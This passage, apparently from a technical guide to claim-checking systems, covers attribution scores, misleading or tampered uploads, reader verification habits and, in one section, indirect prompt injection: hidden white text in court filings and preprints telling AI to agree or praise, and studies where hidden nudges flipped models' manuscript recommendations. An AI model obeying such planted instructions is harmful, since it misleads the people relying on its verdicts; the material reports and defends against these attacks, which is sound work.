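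*ContextCite* removes random sets of sentences from the source text, leaving out each sentence about half the time, and computes the probability of the original answer after each removal. It then fits a simple equation that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the equation is its score. The fitting method favors equations in which most weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

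Tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini compared each method's scores with the actual effect of removing sentences. With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or beat methods based on text similarity or the model's attention values. Attention came close for Llama but did badly for Phi. The result for text similarity suggests that the passage that best matches a verdict may not be the reason for it.

The scores can also help find wrong answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences and asked whether its own answer followed from them. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than when it received the whole text. A claim-checking system could use the scores to flag any verdict whose most influential passages differ from the cited ones.

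### Passages that the model ignores

A system that cites its top search result as the basis for the verdict may be naming a passage the model hardly used. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three models ten passages per question and estimated each passage's influence by removing different combinations of passages. The table shows, for one of their two search models, how often the top search result was not among the three most influential passages.

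| Model | Single facts (PopQA) | Conversational questions (TREC CAsT) | Questions with several answers (QAMPARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 47.0% | 41.0% |

If influence were random, the rate would be 70%, so for Llama and Qwen on PopQA, a passage was no more likely to have influence because it ranked first. The models may not be the cause, since the search may have ranked a useless passage first. The passages were also short, averaging 50 to 90 words, and all three models are small. A developer should measure the rate for the product's own model and files before presenting search rank as an explanation.

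### Masking regions of a page

With a scan or a chart, the software can cover a region of the page image instead of deleting text. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, used this method to label the evidence for 295,554 questions and answers about 237,418 document images. (*CiteVQA* also hid elements to label its evidence, but checked whether a model could still answer.)

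Their score uses perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the words of an answer a higher probability. For an answer of *N* tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes,

log perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ),

where *P*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability of token *t*ᵢ given the page, the question and the earlier tokens. The score of a region is

score = log perplexity with the region masked − log perplexity with the full page.

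Suppose the answer "1,240 returns" has two tokens. With the full page, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the log perplexity is 0.16. With the table row masked, the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.4, and the log perplexity rises to 1.06. The row's score is the increase, 0.90. If masking the page title instead lowers only the first probability, to 0.88, the title scores 0.01. For claim checking, the same calculation works with the words of the verdict.

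De Grandis and colleagues took their questions from existing collections of scanned documents, slides, web pages and papers. A layout parser divided each page into elements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewrote short answers as sentences. The software masked each element in turn and computed its score with the same model. It kept an example only if the best element scored at least 0.1 and at least 0.1 higher than the next. Examples whose source already marked the evidence only needed a best score of at least 0.1.

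Three people marked the evidence in a sample of 100 examples from each source. After filtering, the chosen element matched a human choice in 98.9% of the examples from DocVQA, a collection of scanned documents. That figure falls to 88.0% if examples where DocVQA's own answer is wrong count as failures. A larger Qwen model's choices matched in 58% to 91% of cases before filtering, depending on the source, and in 88% to 97% afterwards.

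The researchers also checked 1,600 examples with a second model, InternVL2.5-8B, which had played no part in choosing the evidence. The figures are average changes in the log probability per token of the answer:

| Version of the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence visible | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Evidence masked | −0.91 | −0.71 |
| Random region of the same size masked | −0.23 | −0.18 |

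Masking the evidence made the answer less likely in 88.9% of cases for InternVL and 98.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The InternVL result is the stronger evidence, because Qwen had selected regions that affected its own answers.

De Grandis and colleagues then asked sixteen models to answer the questions and draw a box around the evidence. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered about 64% of the questions correctly but got both the answer and the box right only about a quarter of the time. VISA-7B, a model trained to mark evidence, came close, and the rest stayed below 10%. After training on the new data, an 8B Qwen model reached 37%. Some of that gain may come from learning where the layout parser draws the edges of its boxes.

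These scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model relied on the region it cited, because the labels record which region mattered for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. A model that answers correctly but boxes a different region may have drawn a poor box, pointed to the wrong place or answered from what it learned in training.

### Where the tests mislead

Removing passages one at a time fails most obviously when two of them contain the same fact. Suppose the probability of "fully supported" is 0.9 with both passages, 0.9 with either one and 0.3 with neither. Removing either one changes nothing, so each appears irrelevant. Randl and colleagues address this with Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. Here, whichever passage is added first raises the probability by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3.

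Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, and Randl and colleagues test only a sample of them. To check a single verdict, it is simpler to group the passages that give the same fact and remove them together. *DocAttriBench* avoids the problem by discarding ambiguous examples, and it also leaves out answers that need several pages. Its results therefore provide little evidence about long reports that repeat a figure in the summary and the tables, or that put a table's column headings on an earlier page.

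Masking can also affect the model's output by making the page look unnatural. Covering a random region lowered the log probability by 0.23 for Qwen, more than twice the 0.1 threshold for accepting evidence. Some random masks may have covered useful text, but a developer should still compare every score with the score from a random mask on the same page. Deleting a sentence from a text can also cause problems, because it can leave a pronoun or a footnote without its reference.

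If the model learned the answer in training, removing the passage may not change the verdict, even if the model used the passage when it was there. Altering the passage is then a better test, but the change has to be believable. The model may reject "Bonn is the capital of Germany" as a mistake, but its training probably included nothing that contradicts a changed number of warranty returns.

When the verdict is "not supported", there is usually no cited passage to remove, so the developer can instead add a supporting sentence to a copy of the file. If the verdict stays the same, the model may be relying on its training instead of the file, or it may never have received the new sentence.

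## Uploaded documents that are false, one-sided or tampered with

A verdict that depends on exactly the passage it cites can still be wrong if the passage is wrong. The tests described so far cannot detect this, because they compare the claim only with the uploaded files. Software can reduce the risk a little by recording where a file came from, looking for signs of tampering and stating in the verdict what has not been checked.

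### Outdated, withdrawn and promotional files

Most misleading uploads are probably honest mistakes, such as uploading last year's price list or a draft that has since been corrected. A retracted paper is harder to recognise, because a PDF downloaded before the retraction won't show it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) mentions archived copies as one way that retracted research misleads scholars, and warns that language models may repeat the findings without mentioning the retraction. A model's memory is a poor safeguard, since the paper may have been retracted after the model was trained. The software should instead look up the paper's current status using its DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals print on the first page.

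For other files, the software can look for a date, an edition number or the word "draft" and show it beside the verdict. It should not use the PDF's creation date, because a 2026 scan of a 2019 report has the newer date in its file properties.

Marketing material is easy to overrate because a brochure often states the claim being checked almost word for word, with a number attached. *MillStone* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. One found that relevance to the topic mattered most in making evidence persuasive to a model, and the other found that adding statistics and quotations to a text greatly improved its rank in searches run by language models. A brochure can be relevant and include statistics without explaining how anyone obtained them. The verdict should therefore name the publisher and treat the brochure as evidence of what the seller says about the product.

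Fabricated research can also persuade models. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, researchers inserted misleading text, some of it citing invented meta-analyses and guidelines, into simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 trials. The text didn't arrive in uploaded files, and some of it cited no studies, so the trials don't measure how often forged reports mislead models. Still, the result is a good reason to look up any study an uploaded file relies on.

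### Several files with one origin

If a user uploads three news articles that give a filter's removal rate as 95%, and all three reprint the manufacturer's press release, the claim appears to have three sources but has only one.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common such copies are and how models treat them. Their program divided each article into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sets of sequences, *A* and *B*, from two articles:

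similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, defined as an article with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6.

The researchers then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers from training. The table shows how many claims each model accepted as true. The three copies had identical text but were attributed to different invented outlets.

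| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models accepted more claims when reports were copied, and the note did not prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim backed by a single report, so copies could do little to raise its acceptance rate. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies made the small models accept more claims without helping them tell true from false. Newer models may handle this better, but prompting alone is unreliable. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling Llama models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but only the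 largest model kept to its original ranking of sources.

It is safer for the software to group the copies before the model judges the claim. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles and showing the model one report from each group. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on how the copies had been made. With grouping, it accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when a model had reworded them and 34% when the rewording also added invented details. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

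Comparing word sequences fails when the text has been reworded. It linked none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. The researchers caught most rewrites with a second test, which measures how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one, but that test recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that came from the same source. Software can therefore often show that two files are copies, but failing to find copying doesn't show that they are independent. To be independent, they would have to describe separate measurements or separate witnesses.

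### Files chosen to favour the claim

If the filter's seller uploads the bench test at pH 7 but leaves out the test after 600 litres of use, searching the upload for contrary evidence will not find the omitted test.

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) suggests that models can be fairly resistant to slanted evidence. Biased prompts changed about half of the documents that a fact-checking system retrieved, but shifted Llama 3.1's final verdicts by only 0 to 4%. This offers little reassurance about uploads, because a user can withhold contrary documents that even a biased search might find.

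The uploaded files may contain clues to what is missing. A report might call itself "part 1 of 3", refer to an absent appendix or mention a later test. The software can list these documents and ask for them. It can also point out that every file comes from the party that benefits from the claim. After that, it has to state the limits in the verdict itself:

| What the system knows | Suggested wording |
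|---|---|
| Two files support the claim | "Supported by the two files supplied; no other sources checked" |
| Both files repeat one test | "Supported by one test, which both files describe" |
| The seller wrote every file | "Supported by the seller's own documents; no independent test supplied" |
| A newer edition may exist | "Supported by the 2023 edition; later editions not checked" |
| The journal has retracted the paper | "The uploaded copy supports the claim, but the journal retracted this paper in 2025" |

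This wording should stay with the verdict when a user copies or exports it. If a slide shows only "fully supported", a colleague would have no reason to ask for the other test.

### Text that software reads and people don't see

Someone can deliberately make a PDF misleading by giving it a text layer that differs from the visible page. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) tested 25 ways of doing this on seven commercial services in March 2026. Each service was affected by between 12 and 21 of them. They counted a service as affected if its model repeated the false content at least once in ten attempts, though most of the failures were consistent. When they removed the manipulation and kept the visible page, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

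These figures count techniques, so they don't show how many real uploads contain such text. They suggest that the fault usually lies in the software that reads the file, since the same 15 techniques affected three Claude models of very different ability. In some of the test files, every word on the page was visible, but the software extracted other words or put them in a different order. A filter for hidden text would find nothing to remove from these files.

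Office files have the same weakness. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five kinds of altered Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, none of which contained an instruction. Each system was misled by at least one kind. A similar mismatch can occur without tampering. A spreadsheet that displays its figures in thousands may show 1,000 but store 1,000,000. Common extraction programs return the stored value, so the number quoted in an evidence link could be missing from the reader's screen.

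### Instructions addressed to the model

Hidden text can also contain instructions for the model. Placing instructions in material the model is processing, so that they don't come from the user or developer, is usually called indirect prompt injection.

In summer 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in his filings, in tiny white type, telling any AI system to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space. The man described the text as an "audit" of the court's systems, but the court does not use AI to process documents. The judge objected that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The court took away his right to file electronically (SC Media, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt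 injection*, 2026).

*Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), an article from the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, reports that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais in May for white text addressed to AI. It also reports that *Nature* found 18 computer science preprints with hidden instructions, some of which demanded a purely positive review.

Such text can work because a language model receives its instructions and the file as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Databases have such a boundary, so developers can completely block the equivalent attack on them. David C thinks this may never be possible for language models and advises developers to limit the damage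 instead.

In a mid-2025 test, hidden instructions worked most of the time. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*) asked four models whether a journal should accept each of 180 medical manuscripts. They then added a hidden sentence asking for the opposite recommendation. In a third round, they kept the sentence but told the model to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

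| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed despite the warning | Hidden text noticed after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Each model judged each version only once, so some of the changes may be variation between runs. This could affect Claude's figures but can hardly explain DeepSeek's. The last two columns are the most useful for designing a checker, because they show that a model can notice the hidden text and still change its recommendation.

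Hidden text praising a document can also make a model miss real faults in it. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted errors in versions of a urology paper and gave them to three small, older models. The models found all the errors in the methods section 56.3% of the time, but only 25.6% of the time when hidden text called the article excellent. A claim checker could likewise overlook a table that contradicts the claim.

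Newer models resist prompt injection much better, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models succeeded in about 3% to 4% of OpenAI's tests.

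If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advises against using such systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Altered and generated images

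If someone changes 15 to 45 on a scanned laboratory report before uploading it, the OCR text and the visible page will agree. The quotation will pass a verbatim check, the box will surround the quoted number, and a reader who opens the link will see 45.

The software can look for contradictions, such as a total that no longer adds up or an amount in figures that differs from the amount in words. Finding none is only weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a careful forger would have kept the details consistent. For an important document, it is better to get a copy from the laboratory or authority that issued it.

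A generated photograph may have no original to compare it with. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of how they made or changed an image, under a standard called Content Credentials. Software can verify the signature, but many websites and messaging apps remove the record, so a missing record does not prove that an image is fake. Even a valid record cannot rule out that someone staged the scene. Without other evidence, the system should limit its verdict to what the image shows, such as "the photograph shows a cracked filter housing" rather than "the housing cracked in use".

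### Defences and their limits

The most direct test for hidden text is to compare the text layer with the visible page. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a program that does this for each block of text. It runs OCR on an image of the block and lists any words in the text layer that the OCR did not find. OCR can sometimes read text too faint for a person to see, so the program blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

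The comparison has to happen before the software converts the file to plain text, because conversion discards the words' colour, size and position. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) found that a filter given only extracted text missed many hidden instructions. Their detector, which also examined the file's structure, correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set. The test files came from a generator, and the researchers do not claim that the detector would do as well on real documents.

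A mismatch does not prove bad intent. Searchable scans normally contain an invisible layer of OCR text, which is harmless if it matches the picture. Liu and Ming's scanner for suspicious structures gave high-confidence font warnings for 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The sensible response to a warning is to withhold the affected passage until a person has looked at the page.

A system can also avoid the text layer by reading only page images. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against hidden text, but only if the service applies it to every page. In their tests, Gemini 3's web chat resisted all 25 techniques in files of 1, 40 and 80 pages. In a 120-page file, 21 of the 25 succeeded, probably because the service had switched to text extraction, and it did not notify the user. Developers who rely on this defence should therefore create the page images themselves instead of leaving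 the choice to the provider. Li estimates that reading images costs about a hundred times as much as extracting text. For Office files, Li's cheaper alternative uses the file's formatting to work out what a person would see and passes only that text to the model. It takes about half a millisecond per document and sends unclear cases to a slower program that renders them.

Developers should also mark file contents as data and tell the model never to follow instructions found there. David C expects such marking to make attacks harder, but warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Limits enforced outside the model are more dependable. A model that reads a stranger's file should have no more permissions than the stranger, so it should not be able to send messages, open other users' files or edit the claim.

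A model can ignore every hidden command in a document and still cite a hidden sentence. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with invisible additions. Both ignored the hidden commands but solved a hidden sixth problem, while noting that it was missing from the printed page. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the test gives no failure rate. A document used to check a claim could similarly contain an invisible test result. It would include no command for the model to refuse, and only a comparison with the visible page would expose it.

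Giving the checker only the cited passage and its context also limits its exposure to instructions in the document. An instruction on page 40 reaches the checker only if the link cites page 40. But the model that reads everything may already have followed that instruction and left out a contrary passage. A plain word search such as BM25 offers some protection because it cannot follow instructions, and the software can pass its results straight to the checker. Neither step helps when the cited passage itself is false.

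The system should also record who supplied each file, when, and where that person got it. The file's fingerprint can show that nobody has changed it since the upload, but cannot reveal earlier changes. If the publisher offers the same document, the software can download it and compare the text of the two copies. Comparing only the fingerprints would raise false alarms, since some websites produce a slightly different PDF for each download.

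The evidence link should open an image of the original page with the passage highlighted. If the quotation came from hidden text, the reader will see a box around empty space or different words. A display rebuilt from the extracted text would hide this problem because it would show the invisible text as normal text. The page image won't reveal instructions in parts of the file that the link doesn't cite, and it displays forged numbers just as it displays genuine ones.

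## How readers check the links and how many to check

An evidence link prevents mistakes only if someone opens it and reads the passage. Recent studies of chatbot users and peer reviewers suggest that people check few of the sources they are given.

### How often people look at sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They gave no instructions about the references, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' average satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

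Twelve students are far too few to estimate how often people in general check references, and the chatbots date from July 2025. The students also had little reason to worry about a mistake, because they were asking questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Someone checking a contract would probably open more links. But the students had been asked to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check the references.

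In a larger study, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants mostly split into two groups: 82 opened at least one web page that was not an AI tool for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened them, so product designers cannot count on readers to open the bad links.

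The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited, probably partly because a search button below the chatbot offered an easy alternative. But a new search doesn't test the cited source. A reader who searches an uploaded report for "lead" may find a passage that supports the claim and never notice that the link points to one that doesn't.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified its answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said always. These are self-reports, and "some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty.

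Experts also check selectively. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewees gave citations a lower priority than other parts of a paper and verified only some of them. The team also examined the reviewer guidelines of six major conferences. Only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none specified how many. In a survey of 30 reviewers reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% did not check references thoroughly.

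The work involved is a large part of the reason. Xu and colleagues used software to flag 2,530 suspicious references in published papers, and a team of 16 needed about a month to check them by hand. They were mainly checking whether the cited works existed, which takes less time than deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

### Better judgement or only more trust

Researchers disagree about whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so they noticed some bad citations. But a random citation is much easier to spot than a passage on the right subject that supports only part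 of the claim.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with source icons, a confidence rating, source icons plus wording about confidence, or nothing extra. These additions had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

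Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. They saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment measured the impression that icons and ratings make and is of little use for judging how people read evidence.

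*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for citations. Its two experiments, each with 90 people, used claims about visits to an online shop. A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw the code behind them, and a third saw citations that showed the steps and results of each calculation. All ten claims in the first experiment were correct, while four of the ten in the second were wrong. The table shows the average ratings, from −3 for "very inaccurate" to +3 for "very accurate".

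| Claims | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Incorrect, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

With no explanation, people in the second experiment rated the wrong claims higher than the right ones. With citations, they clearly told the right claims from the wrong ones. But the software had already marked each wrong claim in red and highlighted the conflicting number beside it, so the result shows that people accept a correct warning, not that they would find an error by themselves or resist a wrong claim whose citation looks sound.

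*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a display can improve judgement. The researchers built a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. In a test, 92 people each completed eight tasks, some with highlights and some without, and the answers they had to verify included correct and incorrect ones. Highlights raised the share of correct judgements from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. The gain is useful, but people with highlights still misjudged almost a quarter of the answers, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

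Yazan and colleagues found no such benefit from ordinary web pages. Participants who visited more of them were no more accurate, while those who consulted additional AI tools were more accurate. This is weak evidence against reading sources. The researchers had taken the wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily lead to the same mistake. Participants also decided for themselves whether to check, so those who checked may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

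Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they tested different things. An icon or a bracketed number mainly affects readers' trust, while evidence they can read in the right place can improve their decisions. The experiments mostly used answers that were simply right or wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often readers notice when an answer overstates its source's support for a claim.

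### Displays that make checking quicker

The simplest improvement is to print the quotation beside the claim. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that people wanted excerpts attached to specific claims and tended to prefer text that expands in place to a pop-up window. The students in the study of nine chatbots hovered more often than they clicked, which is another reason to make the quotation visible without opening anything. The display should include the full sentence and any heading or unit needed to understand it, because many readers will read nothing else from the source.

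The next step is to open the original page at the right place with the passage highlighted. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, applied this to AI agents that browse the web. On 96 tasks, the agents visited an average of 5.2 pages, but only 2.2 contained evidence for the answer. *HANSEL* picks out those pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In a test with 14 people, it reduced the time and perceived effort of the tasks they completed correctly. A link to an uploaded spreadsheet also needs to restore the filters, because a total may be right only when a certain filter is on.

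Software that chooses pages for the reader can also hide evidence. *HANSEL* found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so it missed about one in seven. The reader therefore needs an easy way to reach the rest of the file.

A compound claim is easier to check when each part has its own evidence. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes two earlier systems that do this. Traceable Texts links phrases in an AI-written summary to the matching phrases in the source, and facts&evidence divides a text into claims and checks each against web sources. The paper argues that displays should also explain how a passage supports a claim. For an uploaded report, a label such as "calculated from these two cells" would show the reader that the arithmetic needs checking as well as the numbers.

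Passages that count against a claim should appear next to those that support it, even if the verdict is "fully supported". Otherwise, readers have to think to ask whether there is any evidence against the claim.

A label for second-hand evidence helps when a passage reports someone else's finding. For example, "The manufacturer reports 99% removal" might be labelled "reported by another source".

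Confidence percentages are of limited help because readers interpret them differently. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A reader who believes that has no reason to open the link, so a plain description such as "the quotation is on this page; no one has checked whether it supports the claim" is safer.

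### Citations that unfold in steps

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, combined most of these features in one design and presented it at UIST 2026, a conference on user interfaces. The reader unfolds a citation one step at a time:

1. Clicking a sentence in an AI-written answer divides it into separate claims.
2. Selecting a claim brings up bars that count the supporting and contradicting excerpts. The bars also separate original evidence from second-hand evidence.
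3. Opening a bar lists the excerpts.
4. Choosing an excerpt opens the PDF at the highlighted passage, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
5. If the excerpt cites another work, the reader can expand it to see passages from that work.

The researchers tested the design with 15 doctoral, medical and master's students, nearly all of whom had read more than 20 scientific papers. Each student spent ten minutes examining one claim with attribution gradients and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a program that answers questions about documents and links its answers to passages in them. ChatDOC was a demanding baseline because it had the same cited papers already loaded. The two claims were about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences and how ChatGPT affects the diversity of ideas.

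Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence they had read. A doctoral student with relevant expertise graded the results without knowing which tool each writer had used.

| What the grader rated | Attribution gradients | ChatDOC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specific evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Specific description of the effect | 3.93 | 2.60 |
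| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The students opened source excerpts a median of 20 times when using attribution gradients, and opened a median of two papers when using ChatDOC. They reported comparable effort with both tools. Eight students included both supporting and contradicting evidence in a rewritten claim, six of them after using attribution gradients. One student said that scrolling through ChatDOC's answers "funneled me into agreement".

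The study is small, and one person graded all the rewritten claims. It tested the whole design at once, so a developer can't tell which feature helped most. It also measured how well people understood mixed evidence, which is related to catching a bad link but is a different skill.

An outside judge examined the 113 excerpts that the students might have seen and found that about three quarters of the software's support labels were correct, as were all of its contradiction labels. Its labels for second-hand evidence were much less accurate. Only 46.8% of the excerpts labelled as second-hand support referred to another source. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that readers of scientific papers can often notice this mistake, because second-hand excerpts contain visible citations. The mistake is harder to notice in a business report, which may repeat someone else's figure without a citation.

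The preparation was also too slow for a live product. The team processed the PDFs before the sessions, found some sources by hand and had to leave out a PDF that contained only images of text. A tool for uploaded scans would need reliable OCR to offer the same display.

### How to check one link

A person can check most links with the following steps:

1. Read the claim and write down what the evidence has to establish. Doing this before reading the quotation makes it harder for a plausible passage to set the standard.
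2. Open the cited page in the original file, not in a copy rebuilt from extracted text. Confirm that the file is the right edition and that the quoted words are visible.
3. Read the whole paragraph, the heading above it and any footnote. For a table or chart, read the title, column headings, units and notes.
4. Compare the subject, number, scope, strength and date with those in the claim.
5. Look for contrary text. Search for the subject under its other names, and read any section on exceptions or limits. On a scan without searchable text, look through the relevant pages by eye.
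6. Record the verdict, the reason, the file and the page.

Suppose a user is checking the claim "The cartridge for model A2 lasts six months in a family home". The system answers "fully supported" and cites page 9 of an invented user guide: "Most users replace the cartridge after about six months." The sentence is genuine, but the rest of the page changes its meaning:

| Compare | Claim | Page 9 | Result |
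|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Model A2 | The heading above the paragraph is "Model A1" | Different model |
| Number | Six months | About six months | Match |
| Scope | A family home | A footnote assumes 5 litres a day | Not established |
| Strength | The cartridge lasts six months | Most users replace it then | A habit, not a measured lifetime |
| Date | Current | The guide is from 2023 | Newer edition possible |

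The passage doesn't support the claim. The user then searches the guide for "A2" and finds a table on page 14 that lists a four-month replacement interval for that model's cartridge in household use. The correct verdict is "contradicted", and the link should point to page 14. The record could read: "Page 9 describes A1. Page 14 gives four months for A2 in household use. 2023 edition." A colleague can confirm that in a minute without repeating the search.

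Scope deserves particular care because the condition missing from a claim often appears only in the original source. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. More than 1,700 works have cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.

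Two careful people can disagree about a borderline link. For important claims, a second person should judge the passage without seeing the first person's verdict or the system's. If they disagree, the record should include both people's reasons, because disagreement often means the claim is ambiguous.

### Which links to check

Readers of a report with hundreds of links have to choose which ones to check. *U-Lens* (2026) builds this choice into its study of long AI-written answers. Before participants can submit their judgements, they have to spend five "verification credits" on the content they consider important to verify.

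To protect a decision, readers should choose which links to check by the importance of the claims they support. If a company will buy a filter because of three claims, someone should check the links for all three, however well the system has done before. Suppose 8% of the system's links are bad and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the three links is bad is then 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%.

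To estimate how reliable the whole set of links is, the checker needs a random sample. They number all the links, decide how many to check and pick them with a random number generator. Links chosen for their importance can't be used for this estimate, because they may be easier or harder to get right than the rest. Checking the first 30 would be quicker, but they may all come from the clean summary at the front of a report, while the errors are in scanned appendices.

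Before starting, the checker should define a bad link, for example as any link that points to the wrong page or to a passage that doesn't justify the verdict. The checker should also fix the sample size in advance, because someone who stops after a long run of good links will tend to underestimate the error rate.

The time each check takes limits how many links readers can check. At five minutes per link, 50 links take a little over four hours. The tasks in the *PageGuide* study took just over a minute each, but they didn't require the full comparison described above.

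### No errors in 30 links

Suppose a checker examines 30 random links and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and each link is an independent draw, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰.

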